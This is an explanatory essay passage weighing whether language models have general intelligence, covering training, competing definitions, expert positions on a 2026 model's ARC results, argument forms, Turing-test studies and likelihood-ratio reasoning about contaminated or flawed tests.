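# Do language models have general intelligence? The evidence from behaviour and architecture

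## What does it mean to say that a language model has general intelligence?

General intelligence is the ability to deal competently with a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Human beings are the standard example, and the standard counterexample is a pocket calculator, which outdoes every human at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, fall somewhere between the two, and researchers disagree about where. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about definitions, since many of them frame the question in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a phrase with several meanings. Neuroscience has no complete theory of how the human brain produces general intelligence, so nobody can settle the question by comparing a language model with such a theory. Both sides argue instead from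 what the models can and cannot do, how they are designed and how they learn.

### How a language model works

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce an answer, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Nearly all current models use the transformer design, which sends each token through a fixed number of layers of computation.

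In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the network over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code, and compare its prediction at each position with the token that came next. If the network gave that token probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. The developers don't program in any grammar or geography. The network learns whatever regularities reduce the penalty, and these include facts as well as spelling, because a text about Peru is easier to predict if the name of the capital is stored in the weights.

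A freshly pretrained model is good at continuing documents but little else. Given a question, it may continue with a second question, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further, first on sample answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. The grader may be a person, a second network that imitates people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check that the answer is right or the program works. Unlike pretraining, which favours text that resembles what people have written, reinforcement learning favours text that succeeds at the task, whether or not anyone has written anything like it. The common description of a language model as an imitator of its training data therefore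 fits the pretrained model much better than the finished one.

A language model passes every token through the same number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do for each one. It can partly get around this limit by writing a chain of thought, which is text it produces before its answer and uses as input for later steps. To multiply 47 by 86 without one, a model must produce the first digit of the product before it has written down any working. With one, it can write that 47 times 80 is 3,760 and that 47 times 6 is 282, and then add the two. Reasoning models are language models trained through reinforcement learning to use long chains of thought, in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes drop it.

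A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but the model can still pick up a new task from material in its prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, and what the model learns this way lasts only while the material stays in the prompt. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use the example of "equiantonyms", a made-up term for opposites with the same number of letters. A model that reads this definition can offer "give" and "take", although no developer planned for the task.

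Most people now use language models through a harness, the software that calls the model repeatedly, stores its notes and lets it use tools such as a web browser. The harness can greatly affect how well a model performs. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the foundation ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses on a set of small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation's standard harness carried forward only the notes the model wrote for itself, while the second also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. With the second harness, the same model's score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% at the highest reasoning setting and from 17.5% to 98.0% at the low setting. The best run reached 99.9%.

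Whether to credit the model with that gain is a matter of judgement. The second harness could be seen as outside help, or as removing a disadvantage that human players never had, since people remember what they were thinking a move ago. ARC Prize expects a future AGI to manage under the standard conditions. In a further set-up, the model could write and run its own programs, and ARC Prize attributed those results to the model and its tools together. A claim about "GPT-6 Astra" may therefore be about the network or the larger system around it, and the two can score very differently on the same test.

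### Four definitions and one invented system

Four definitions of general intelligence matter for this debate, and they give different results even in quite simple cases. An imaginary system called Almanac, for example, answers questions in medicine, law, mathematics and engineering about as well as a good practitioner, writes decent short stories and speaks forty languages. It was trained on more text than a person could read in ten thousand lifetimes. To become a fair amateur at a board game that nobody has played before, it needs 5,000 practice games, while a person needs twenty.

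The most permissive of the four definitions, which Almanac easily meets, comes from Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities. Breadth means abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance in them. They judge what is sufficient by clear cases, above all individual humans, none of whom is good at everything. According to Johnson's account of the essay for the University of California, the definition does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike architecture or abilities beyond the human range. Chen and colleagues also disregard how long the learning took, pointing out that a chess master who needed ten years plays as well as one who needed only a year.

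Chen and colleagues start from the informal idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later dismiss the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Daniel Story noticed a problem with this. Some of the cognitive tasks that humans do involve moving about and handling things, so the demand for a body follows from the idea they started with. Much depends on which tasks count, and the definition doesn't specify them.

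François Chollet, the computer scientist who devised the ARC tests, would not count Almanac as generally intelligent. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill at a task shows little by itself, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks. Roughly, it is the difficulty of the generalisation that a system achieves, divided by the sum of the knowledge it started with and the experience it used. Almanac uses 250 times as much experience as a person to learn the board game, and its skill in law and medicine counts for very little because it took ten thousand lifetimes of reading to acquire. ARC Prize defines AGI more briefly as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

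One difficulty with this definition is deciding when to start counting. ARC Prize counts the actions a player takes within a game, and by that count GPT-6 Astra, in the more generous harness, beat the median human on 96% of levels. Including all of pretraining would give a far worse figure for the same performance. One could reply that humans also start with a large inheritance from evolution, which nobody counts.

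Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most formal definition in 2007. In their framework an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards from it, and the intelligence of an agent π is the sum

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so that simple environments weigh more than complicated ones. Ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. This has an odd consequence for Almanac. A program that generated a courtroom or a hospital would be enormously long, and so Almanac's professional skills add next to nothing to its score. What counts is how it fares in very simple worlds, most of them quite unlike anything in its reading. It learns slowly there, but it learns, and the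 price of slowness depends on whether the rewards come early or late. The outcome is a number, and nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus treat Legg and Hutter's definition as part of the original meaning of AGI and see no evidence that anyone has met the original standards. This is a fair challenge under the spirit of the definition, which is success across a broad range of environments. But the formula itself can only be used to rank agents, and someone would have to add a threshold before a system could meet or miss it.

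Psychologists use "general intelligence" in another sense. Since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, they have known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, can summarise this tendency as a single general factor, g. Because g describes differences within a population of test-takers, a tester could not use it to judge Almanac on its own. If the tester ran Almanac and 300 other systems through many tests, and the systems that did well at law also tended to do well at chess and poetry, there would be a general factor among them and Almanac would have a score on it. A high score would show only that Almanac did better than the others, which might all be poor.

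### Human-level and human-like

How good a system is and how general it is are separate questions. Musser distinguishes the two in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, noting that calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but could barely put a sentence together. The term AGI tends to blur this distinction. *Turing cycles* (2026), a response to Chen and colleagues, criticises them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". This matters because many readers now take the longer phrase to mean a machine that equals or surpasses people at everything, which is much more than breadth.

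Performing as well as people is different from working as people do. A chess program that examines millions of positions for each move plays far above human level but is not at all human-like. A program that reproduced the typical subtraction mistakes of eight-year-olds would be human-like but bad at subtraction. Chen and colleagues claim that language models are human-level, and they say explicitly that intelligence need not follow the human design. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that the word "intelligence" suggests a humanlike process behind results that came about by other means. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the process is humanlike, but the warning is still useful because readers may well infer it.

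Language models probably differ from people in how their abilities fit together. Brain damage can destroy a person's language and leave mathematics, chess and musical composition intact, but Agüera y Arcas told Musser that no clean line divides linguistic abilities from reasoning in language models. This is evidence against their being humanlike, but it doesn't bear directly on whether their intelligence is general. Similarly, a mistake that no person would make shows that a model works differently, but it takes a further argument to show that the model lacks general intelligence. In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig drew a similar distinction between two kinds of criticism. Some critics hold that a system must be built a certain way to count as AGI, whatever it can do. Others predict that a system built the wrong way will fail. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig rejected the first kind because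 they thought a good enough test should suffice, and welcomed the second because a system can refute it by passing the test.

### Who holds which view

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics, in which 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up the approaches of the time would yield AGI. The result reflects opinion a year and a half before GPT-6 Astra. The question was also only about where scaling would lead, so a respondent could answer "unlikely" and still believe that a new training method would produce AGI, or that existing models already had some general intelligence.

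Chen and colleagues said in February 2026 that language models have general intelligence. According to Johnson, they sort the evidence into three tiers (Turing-test, expert and superhuman) and hold that the leading models have reached the first two. Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, had made much the same claim in 2023, when models still made mistakes in simple arithmetic. They cited the range of topics, tasks, languages and media that the models could handle, as well as in-context learning. Agüera y Arcas still held this view in September 2026, when he told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He reasoned that predicting text well requires so much knowledge of the world that other abilities come with it.

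Some company executives have joined them, usually using a different definition. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as systems that act largely on their own and do better than people at most economically valuable work, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes. Earlier in 2026, R&D World (2026) quoted the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying he was "70 to 80% there". At the launch of Astra on 3 September, he went further and suggested that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports his remark along with outside evaluators' doubts. Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived. His working definition earlier in the year had been an AI agent that creates a briefly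 popular app worth a billion dollars, and he said 100,000 such agents had no chance of building another Nvidia.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, says they do not have general intelligence. He, Quattrociocchi and Capraro argue that high scores on known tests are a poor guide to flexibility in the real world. In his first reaction to Astra, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and was delighted that it built explicit symbolic models of the games it played, something he had urged on the field for years. He did not accept the games as proof of AGI, expected the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks, and said the key unknown was how robust the new ability was. Days later, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026), he estimated that Astra might satisfy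 one or two of the ten criteria that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence, because such systems cannot predict the consequences of actions in the physical world (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Astra did not change his mind. He repeated in Paris on 16 September that language models are no viable path to humanlike intelligence, and said in Seoul on 12 October that they do not reliably understand physical laws, as Nam (2026) puts it in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. His company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative. In Seoul he also conceded that mathematics and software are exceptions to his view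 that today's AI replays the knowledge humanity has accumulated (Park Ji-eun, iNews24, 2026). Reinforcement learning can use automatic checks in those two fields, so these exceptions may be due more to the training than to the subjects.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute would reframe the question. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, an August 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, she says that AI is a kind of "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms, and that science lacks adequate methods for measuring it. She wants researchers to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, because they too cannot explain themselves.

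The last group answers "not yet". Chollet appears to belong to it, judging by ARC Prize, which he co-founded. In a September analysis that he reviewed before publication, ARC Prize called Astra meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI, because the games are closed and rule-bound, unlike the world. Joscha Bach, who championed AGI before the companies did, has an objection close to Chollet's. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a human and learnt more from it. Ben Goertzel, another researcher of that generation, uses Astra but finds that it lacks a creative spark and does nothing he could not do himself more slowly.

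Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has shifted the most on how soon AGI will arrive, though he has kept the same definition of it. In January he said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, which he defined as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the highest creativity. In April he listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the things still missing, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Later in the year he expected AGI within two to three years, still defining it as the full cognitive range of the human brain, as Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports. He has also proposed a test for AGI, which Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, calls the Einstein Test. The test is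 to train a system only on what physicists knew in 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

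## How can the question be argued without knowing how the brain works?

People judge one another's intelligence without knowing anything about neurons. A teacher can test whether a pupil understands fractions by setting a problem the pupil hasn't seen before. Most arguments about language models also start from something observable, and whether our lack of a theory of the brain matters depends on the form of the argument.

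### Arguments from a missing ability

Many arguments against general intelligence in language models have this form, where A is some ability:

1. Any system with general intelligence can do A.
2. This model cannot do A.
3. Therefore this model does not have general intelligence.

A critic can argue that a language model lacks general intelligence without referring to the brain. For example, the critic could argue that general intelligence requires the ability to learn the rules of a simple new game by playing it, and that the model lacks this ability. This argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if both premises are true, so the critic has to show that both are.

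One plainly intelligent person who cannot do A is enough to refute premise 1, because nearly everyone in the debate accepts that humans have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues use this method against the claim that general intelligence requires a body. Their example is Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Will Conner objected that Hawking still had a living body and made his own decisions. The example shows that a person can be intelligent while barely able to move, but it doesn't show that intelligence is possible without a body.

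It is easier to refute a requirement for intelligence by observation than to establish one. Every intelligent person has a liver, but nobody thinks intelligence requires one. A critic who points to a feature that language models lack therefore has to explain why it matters, and the explanation usually comes from the definition of general intelligence. For example, slow learning is a serious shortcoming under Chollet's definition but irrelevant under Chen and colleagues'.

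The dispute over agency is an example of such an argument. Conner suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them. Chen and colleagues grant that language models do not start anything unprompted, but reply that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it only ever answered questions. This reply appeals to intuition, and Conner wanted an argument. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) offered one for Conner's requirement, arguing that nobody has specified the task in an open-ended situation, so a system that cannot choose a goal leaves part of the problem to its user. This is a good reason to accept premise 1. It also makes premise 2 harder to defend, because another commenter pointed out that reasoning models already set themselves subgoals and return to them after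 a dead end. The same commenter suspected that companies prevent their products from choosing their own goals for safety reasons, and noted that researchers have built agents that invent their own.

If that suspicion is right, the models do not form goals of their own. But Premise 2 requires the stronger claim that they cannot, and a single failed test does not establish that, because a capable system can fail a badly designed test.

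The architectural version of the argument replaces the failed test with a fact about the network's design:

1. Any system with general intelligence can do A.
2. Doing A requires a certain kind of computation, C.
3. No network of this design can carry out C.
4. Therefore no network of this design has general intelligence.

For example, if A is following an arbitrarily long list of instructions, C might be a number of successive steps that grows with the list, which a fixed number of layers cannot perform in a single pass. Premises 2 and 3 are claims about the mathematics of computation, and premise 2 would apply equally to a brain, a chip or a clerk with a pencil. Premise 1 is again the weak point, because no person can follow an arbitrarily long list either. Most people working in their heads would lose their place long before the thousandth instruction. They would get much further with pencil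 and paper, but then a fair comparison would let the model write a chain of thought. An architectural argument succeeds only if people can do A and the model cannot do it under comparable conditions.

### Arguments from a missing brain feature

The lack of a theory of the brain does block a different argument:

1. Human brains have feature F.
2. Language models lack F.
3. Therefore language models lack general intelligence.

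Both premises of this argument can be true and the conclusion false. Birds flap their wings and airliners don't, but airliners fly. The argument is valid only if we add the premise that general intelligence requires F. Engineers know that flight doesn't require flapping, because a heavy aircraft has to push air downwards to stay up and flapping is only one way to do that. Neuroscientists have no comparable account of which features of the brain produce general intelligence and which are incidental.

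Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, list three differences between people and language models. The models learn from vastly more text. They learn by backpropagation, an algorithm that adjusts the weights by tracing an error back through every layer, and neuroscientists consider it implausible that a brain does this. They can also consult thousands of earlier words exactly, which human working memory cannot do. Kodner and colleagues conclude that the underlying mechanisms are probably quite different. That conclusion is reasonable, but none of these differences is evidence against general intelligence unless someone shows that a generally intelligent system couldn't be built that way.

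Multiple realizability is the idea that different physical mechanisms can produce the same mental ability. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) illustrates it with chess, which people can play on a wooden board, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand. A piece is a pawn because of where it starts and how it may move, whatever it is made of. Most philosophers accept that multiple realizability is possible, but the proposed real examples from different species are controversial. The idea allows for a transformer with general intelligence but gives no reason to think that one exists.

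Facts about the brain are still relevant. McGrath and Russin imagine a spectator who doesn't know the rules of chess. If all the pieces in the front row were the same size and shape, the spectator could reasonably guess that they all move in the same way. That guess would be useful, even though coconuts used as pieces would have given no such clue. Similarly, a feature of the brain can be a clue to what general intelligence requires. Researchers could follow it up by building systems with and without the feature and comparing how they cope with unfamiliar tasks.

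### Why matching behaviour does not prove a matching mechanism

People who affirm general intelligence can also claim too much from a comparison with humans. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) found that neuroscientists often observe that a network's answers or internal activity correlate with those of humans, and infer that the network does what humans do. The inference is valid if such a correlation implies that the network does what humans do, but Guest and Martin argue that the researchers themselves don't believe this. Engineers can alter an image imperceptibly so that a network classifies a panda as a gibbon, which no person would do. If the implication held, this mistake would show that the network's answers had never correlated with human ones. Researchers don't draw that conclusion, but continue to accept the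 correlation and try to improve the network.

The researchers can defend the reverse claim, that if a network does what humans do, its behaviour should correlate with theirs. But inferring from the correlation that the network does what humans do is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. In the same way, a wet street does not prove that it has rained, because someone may have washed it.

Guest and Martin give the example of two mantelpiece clocks that look the same and show the same time, though one contains clockwork and the other a microchip. Opening one would not show what is inside the other. Similarly, a language model that answers as a person would need not have reached its answer as a person does. But both clocks tell the time, and if general intelligence is a matter of what a system can do, a difference in mechanism does not count against a model having it.

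A difference in mechanism sometimes matters, as Kodner and colleagues show with an example from the philosopher Rosa Cao. Two students pass an exam, one because she understood the material and the other because she cheated. Their papers may be identical, but the cheat will probably fail a new exam on the same material if she can't cheat again, whereas the two clocks will still agree tomorrow. An objection to how language models reach their answers therefore matters when it predicts where they will fail, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig welcomed that kind of criticism.

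Ned Block described the best-known case of good behaviour without intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who write out every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour of typing and store them all in a machine. Whenever a person types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly the words exchanged so far and prints the next line. It converses as well as a person for an hour, but it only matches strings of letters. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence and that its replies display only the intelligence of the programmers.

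No one could build this machine. Suppose that a conversation lasts just 300 words and that only three words would be sensible at each point. The machine would then have to store 3^300 conversations, or about 10^143, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A language model with a trillion weights cannot hold such a list, so it must produce most of its replies in some other way. This rules out the lookup table as an explanation of what language models do, but it doesn't show that the other way is intelligent.

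The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who used the example at Daily Nous against Chen and colleagues, thinks the table's size doesn't matter. Even a table that filled a million universes would show that good output does not guarantee intelligence. Maudlin is right about that, so we cannot simply define intelligence as producing the right output. He also says that language models prove an unintelligent system with generally good output can be much smaller than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what the two sides disagree about.

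Block's machine also doesn't meet the definition of general intelligence as competence that extends to unfamiliar tasks. Its programmers have prepared a reply to every possible remark within the hour, so none of its tasks in that time are unfamiliar, and it has no replies after the hour ends.

### The inference from behaviour to intelligence

Behaviour can support the case for general intelligence without proving it. In their essay in *Nature*, Chen and colleagues say that we infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and that we should do the same for machines. They think that no single test is decisive but that evidence accumulates. This is an inference to the best explanation. A doctor reasons this way when fever, a rash and a recent journey together suggest one disease, although each alone would fit many.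 The conclusion may be wrong, and it depends on how well rival explanations account for the same evidence.

Johnson describes Chen and colleagues' three tiers of evidence. The lowest, the Turing-test tier, consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier consists of gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any human makes. Chen and colleagues add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models have already provided.

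*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) provides experimental support for the lowest tier. Each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. Nearly 500 people took part, some of them students in San Diego and the rest from an online panel. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, interrogators chose it over the real person as the human 73% of the time. LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions, reached 56%. The researchers also ran a replication with 15-minute conversations.

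If interrogators had noticed no difference between the machine and the human, they would have picked the machine about half the time. They picked it 73% of the time, so they evidently noticed something and took it for a sign of humanity. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen attributes the models' success to making humanlike mistakes rather than showing how much they knew. Without a character to play, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, scored 23%, slightly more than the 21% of GPT-4o, a far more capable model. A test that gives those two similar scores is a poor measure of competence, and Bergen thinks it increasingly measures humanlikeness.

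The choice of interrogator also matters. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes credulous judges, who just have a friendly conversation, from incredulous ones, who are experts and probe for weaknesses. He therefore prefers to ask whether a system consistently passes many such tests with many judges, rather than whether it has passed "the" Turing test. Jones and Bergen's interrogators knew that one of their partners was a machine, so they weren't entirely credulous, but a student with five minutes is not an expert examiner. Chen and colleagues' expert tier is stronger evidence, because it includes tasks such as mathematical proofs, where a charming personality doesn't help.

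Quattrociocchi and colleagues reject the inference at both tiers. They argue that a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) isolates a narrow skill under controlled conditions, and that developers increasingly train their models on the benchmarks themselves or on very similar material. Even without such training, they argue, good behaviour can come from something other than general intelligence. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons that had learnt to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without people could also sort photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that the birds could reason flexibly about people.

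The pigeon example shows that success on new items of one kind does not guarantee success on other kinds of task. It is a weaker objection to Chen and colleagues' argument, which depends on success in many kinds of task. If the pigeons had also succeeded at a wide range of tasks, the conclusion about them would have been different.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence, including an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weak evidence about intelligence, because a company may hire able people and make no more money, and the returns on a new technology depend on its price and how quickly firms reorganise around it. The studies they cite on how few workplace tasks AI can perform date from 2023, long before the models Chen and colleagues assessed.

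Their most direct evidence is *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), in which Loru and colleagues compared how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, the two groups worked under identical conditions and often reached the same verdicts, but used systematically different criteria. When the evidence about a controversial source was sparse or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, citing the uncertainty. The models tended to give confident verdicts on the same sources, even when the uncertainty was stated explicitly in the material they were given.

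This is good evidence that the models did not judge as people do. It also points to a real weakness, since a judge who is equally sure of strong and weak cases will mislead anyone who relies on the verdicts. A conclusion about general intelligence would also require the premise that a generally intelligent system adjusts its confidence to the evidence. Many people don't, at least in some areas of their lives, and Chen and colleagues make a similar point about false memories and cognitive biases. The finding would count for more if the models proved unable to weigh uncertainty whatever the field or instructions. Still, the difference showed up in behaviour as soon as the researchers looked at confidence as well as verdicts. More detailed behavioural tests can evidently give some insight into the process behind a judgement, even if, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold, behavioural similarity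 alone gives none.

### What a system's history adds

Chen and colleagues want to judge people and machines by the same evidence. Maudlin agrees that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but points out that an inference to the best explanation must take account of everything we know. When we hear a clever answer from a person, we know that a human brain produced it, and we give less credit if the person had a phone to hand. Shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but they would have to look harder in a town full of people who make convincing imitations. Similarly, we know that engineers built language models and that the models did not grow up or go to school. Maudlin concludes that an inference that is sound for a person can fail for a machine that behaves the same way.

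The general principle is hard to dispute, but it doesn't determine how much any particular fact should count, and facts about training can count in either direction. A model that has read most of the published exam questions in a subject deserves less credit for passing an exam in it. In the other direction, a commenter at Leiter Reports pointed to the models' reinforcement learning and to studies of circuits inside language models that carry out recognisable algorithms. The circuit findings are also part of everything we know.

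In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the same asymmetry. We do not fully know how the human mind produces intelligent behaviour, but we do know that language models work through the statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci holds that this mechanism is enough to explain what they do, so we need not infer intelligence as well. On this view, establishing general intelligence in a machine would require behaviour that its known mechanism could not fully explain.

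No machine could pass that test, because its mechanism accounts for whatever it does. This would be as true of an exact electronic copy of a brain as of a calculator. If neuroscientists completed their theory of the brain, the same reasoning would make human intelligence superfluous too, unless one exempts humans because the concept of intelligence comes from them. Besides, "token prediction" describes what pretraining rewards, but leaves open how a network predicts well. One network might memorise phrases while another works out the answer. They would perform very differently on unfamiliar problems, so knowing the training goal is not enough to tell whether a model has general intelligence.

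Salvaggio has a better version of the worry, which is that treating thoughtful-looking text as evidence of thought is circular, because engineers optimised language models to produce such text. This is a good objection to the Turing test and any other test where the grader goes by the impression an answer makes, but a poor one to tests with an independent check. Salvaggio acknowledges that a program either runs or doesn't, and grants that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes.

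Knowledge of a system's history is most useful when it predicts a particular failure. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter, who runs Leiter Reports, gave an example in the same discussion. Judges write opinions as if only the law and the legally relevant facts decided the case, but policy or political preferences sometimes play a part too. A model that learns from written opinions never sees those reasons. Leiter therefore expects it to decide cases as a law student would, by the official rules, and reports that law professors have found this. One commenter replied that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That is a fair reply, since an intelligent person with the same reading would probably make the same mistake. Still, Leiter's argument makes a prediction that others can check, and Vannacci's does not.

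### How much a pass or a failure shows

Some arithmetic helps show how background knowledge should affect the verdict. The likelihood ratio of a test result is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival. The odds one should give after the test are the odds one gave before it multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose a system is either general or narrow, and a general system would fail a certain test with probability 0.1 and a narrow one with probability 0.8. If the system fails, someone who started with even odds should think it 89% probable that the system is narrow, because failure is eight times as probable for a narrow system.

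Now suppose that the test's format makes any system fail half the time, regardless of ability, perhaps because the grading program rejects correct answers in an unsupported layout. A general system then fails with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and a narrow one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The ratio drops from 8 to about 1.6, so the same failure is much weaker evidence that the system is narrow. Someone who started with even odds should end up only 62% confident that it is.

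Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, similarly weakens the evidence from a success. On the sound test, a general system succeeds with probability 0.9 and a narrow one with probability 0.2, a ratio of 4.5 in favour of generality. If there is an even chance that the answers leaked into the training data, and any system trained on them passes, the probabilities become 0.95 and 0.6, and the ratio is again only about 1.6.

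| Condition of the test | Result | Probability if general | Probability if narrow | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Failure | 0.10 | 0.80 | 8 for narrow |
| Format defeats any system half the time | Failure | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.6 for narrow |
| Answers leaked with probability one half | Failure | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 for narrow |
| Sound | Success | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 for general |
| Format defeats any system half the time | Success | 0.45 | 0.10 | 4.5 for general |
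| Answers leaked with probability one half | Success | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 for general |

A bad test format weakens the evidence from failures but not from successes, because a system that passes despite the format has still passed. Contamination has the opposite effect. Researchers disagree about which kind of result is more informative. Warstadt and Bowman, who study how networks learn grammar, consider successes more informative, because a failure may only reflect the current state of the technology. Kodner and colleagues favour failures, because a success may come from a shortcut. They cite a multiple-choice test about pictures on which networks scored 65.7%. When the networks saw only the four possible answers, without the picture or the question, they still scored 52.9%, while guessing would have given 25%. Both concerns are valid, so which result is more informative depends on which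 flaw the test has. Kodner and colleagues also note that a failure is evidence only against the model that failed, not against neural networks as a class.

The same arithmetic applies to Chen and colleagues' claim that evidence accumulates. Suppose that a model passes ten tests, each with an even chance that its answers leaked. If the leaks are independent, the ten ratios of about 1.6 multiply to about 99 in favour of generality, and the claim is correct. But if a single cause leaks either all ten sets of answers or none, the combined ratio is only about 1.3, because a leak would also produce a perfect record. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are therefore right that success on many benchmarks can be weak evidence when one flaw could explain all of it. A model that passes an exam, proves a new theorem and repairs an unfamiliar program gives stronger evidence, since it is hard to think of a single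 leak that would cover all three.

A tester can estimate all of these probabilities without a theory of the brain. People have general intelligence, so the share of people who fail a test is a reasonable first estimate of how often a general system would fail it. That estimate can be too low for a machine if the test's format is awkward for machines and easy for people. To estimate how a narrow system would do, a tester can look at systems that everyone agrees are narrow. But today's language models are unlike any of those systems, and the two sides disagree most about this estimate. Chen and colleagues think a narrow system would be very unlikely to do well at so many different things, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues think it quite likely, given how much the developers train for the tests.

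The two hypotheses are also simplifications. *Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to Chen and colleagues' question may be yes in one sense and no in another. A tester can allow for this by applying the same method to one ability at a time, such as learning new rules or keeping track of a long argument. Fresh questions are easier to write for more specific abilities, and a success on fresh questions is stronger evidence. If the chance of a leak falls from one half to one in twenty, the ratio for a success rises from 1.6 to 3.8.

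## When does a failed test show that an ability is missing?

A nervous student can fail an exam on material she knows well. Linguists and psychologists therefore distinguish competence, what a person can do under suitable conditions, from performance, what the person does on a given test. Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965 to explain why people who know the grammar of their language still produce ungrammatical sentences, for example when they forget how a sentence began or make a slip of the tongue. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines, arguing that a machine may do worse than people only because researchers tested the two differently.

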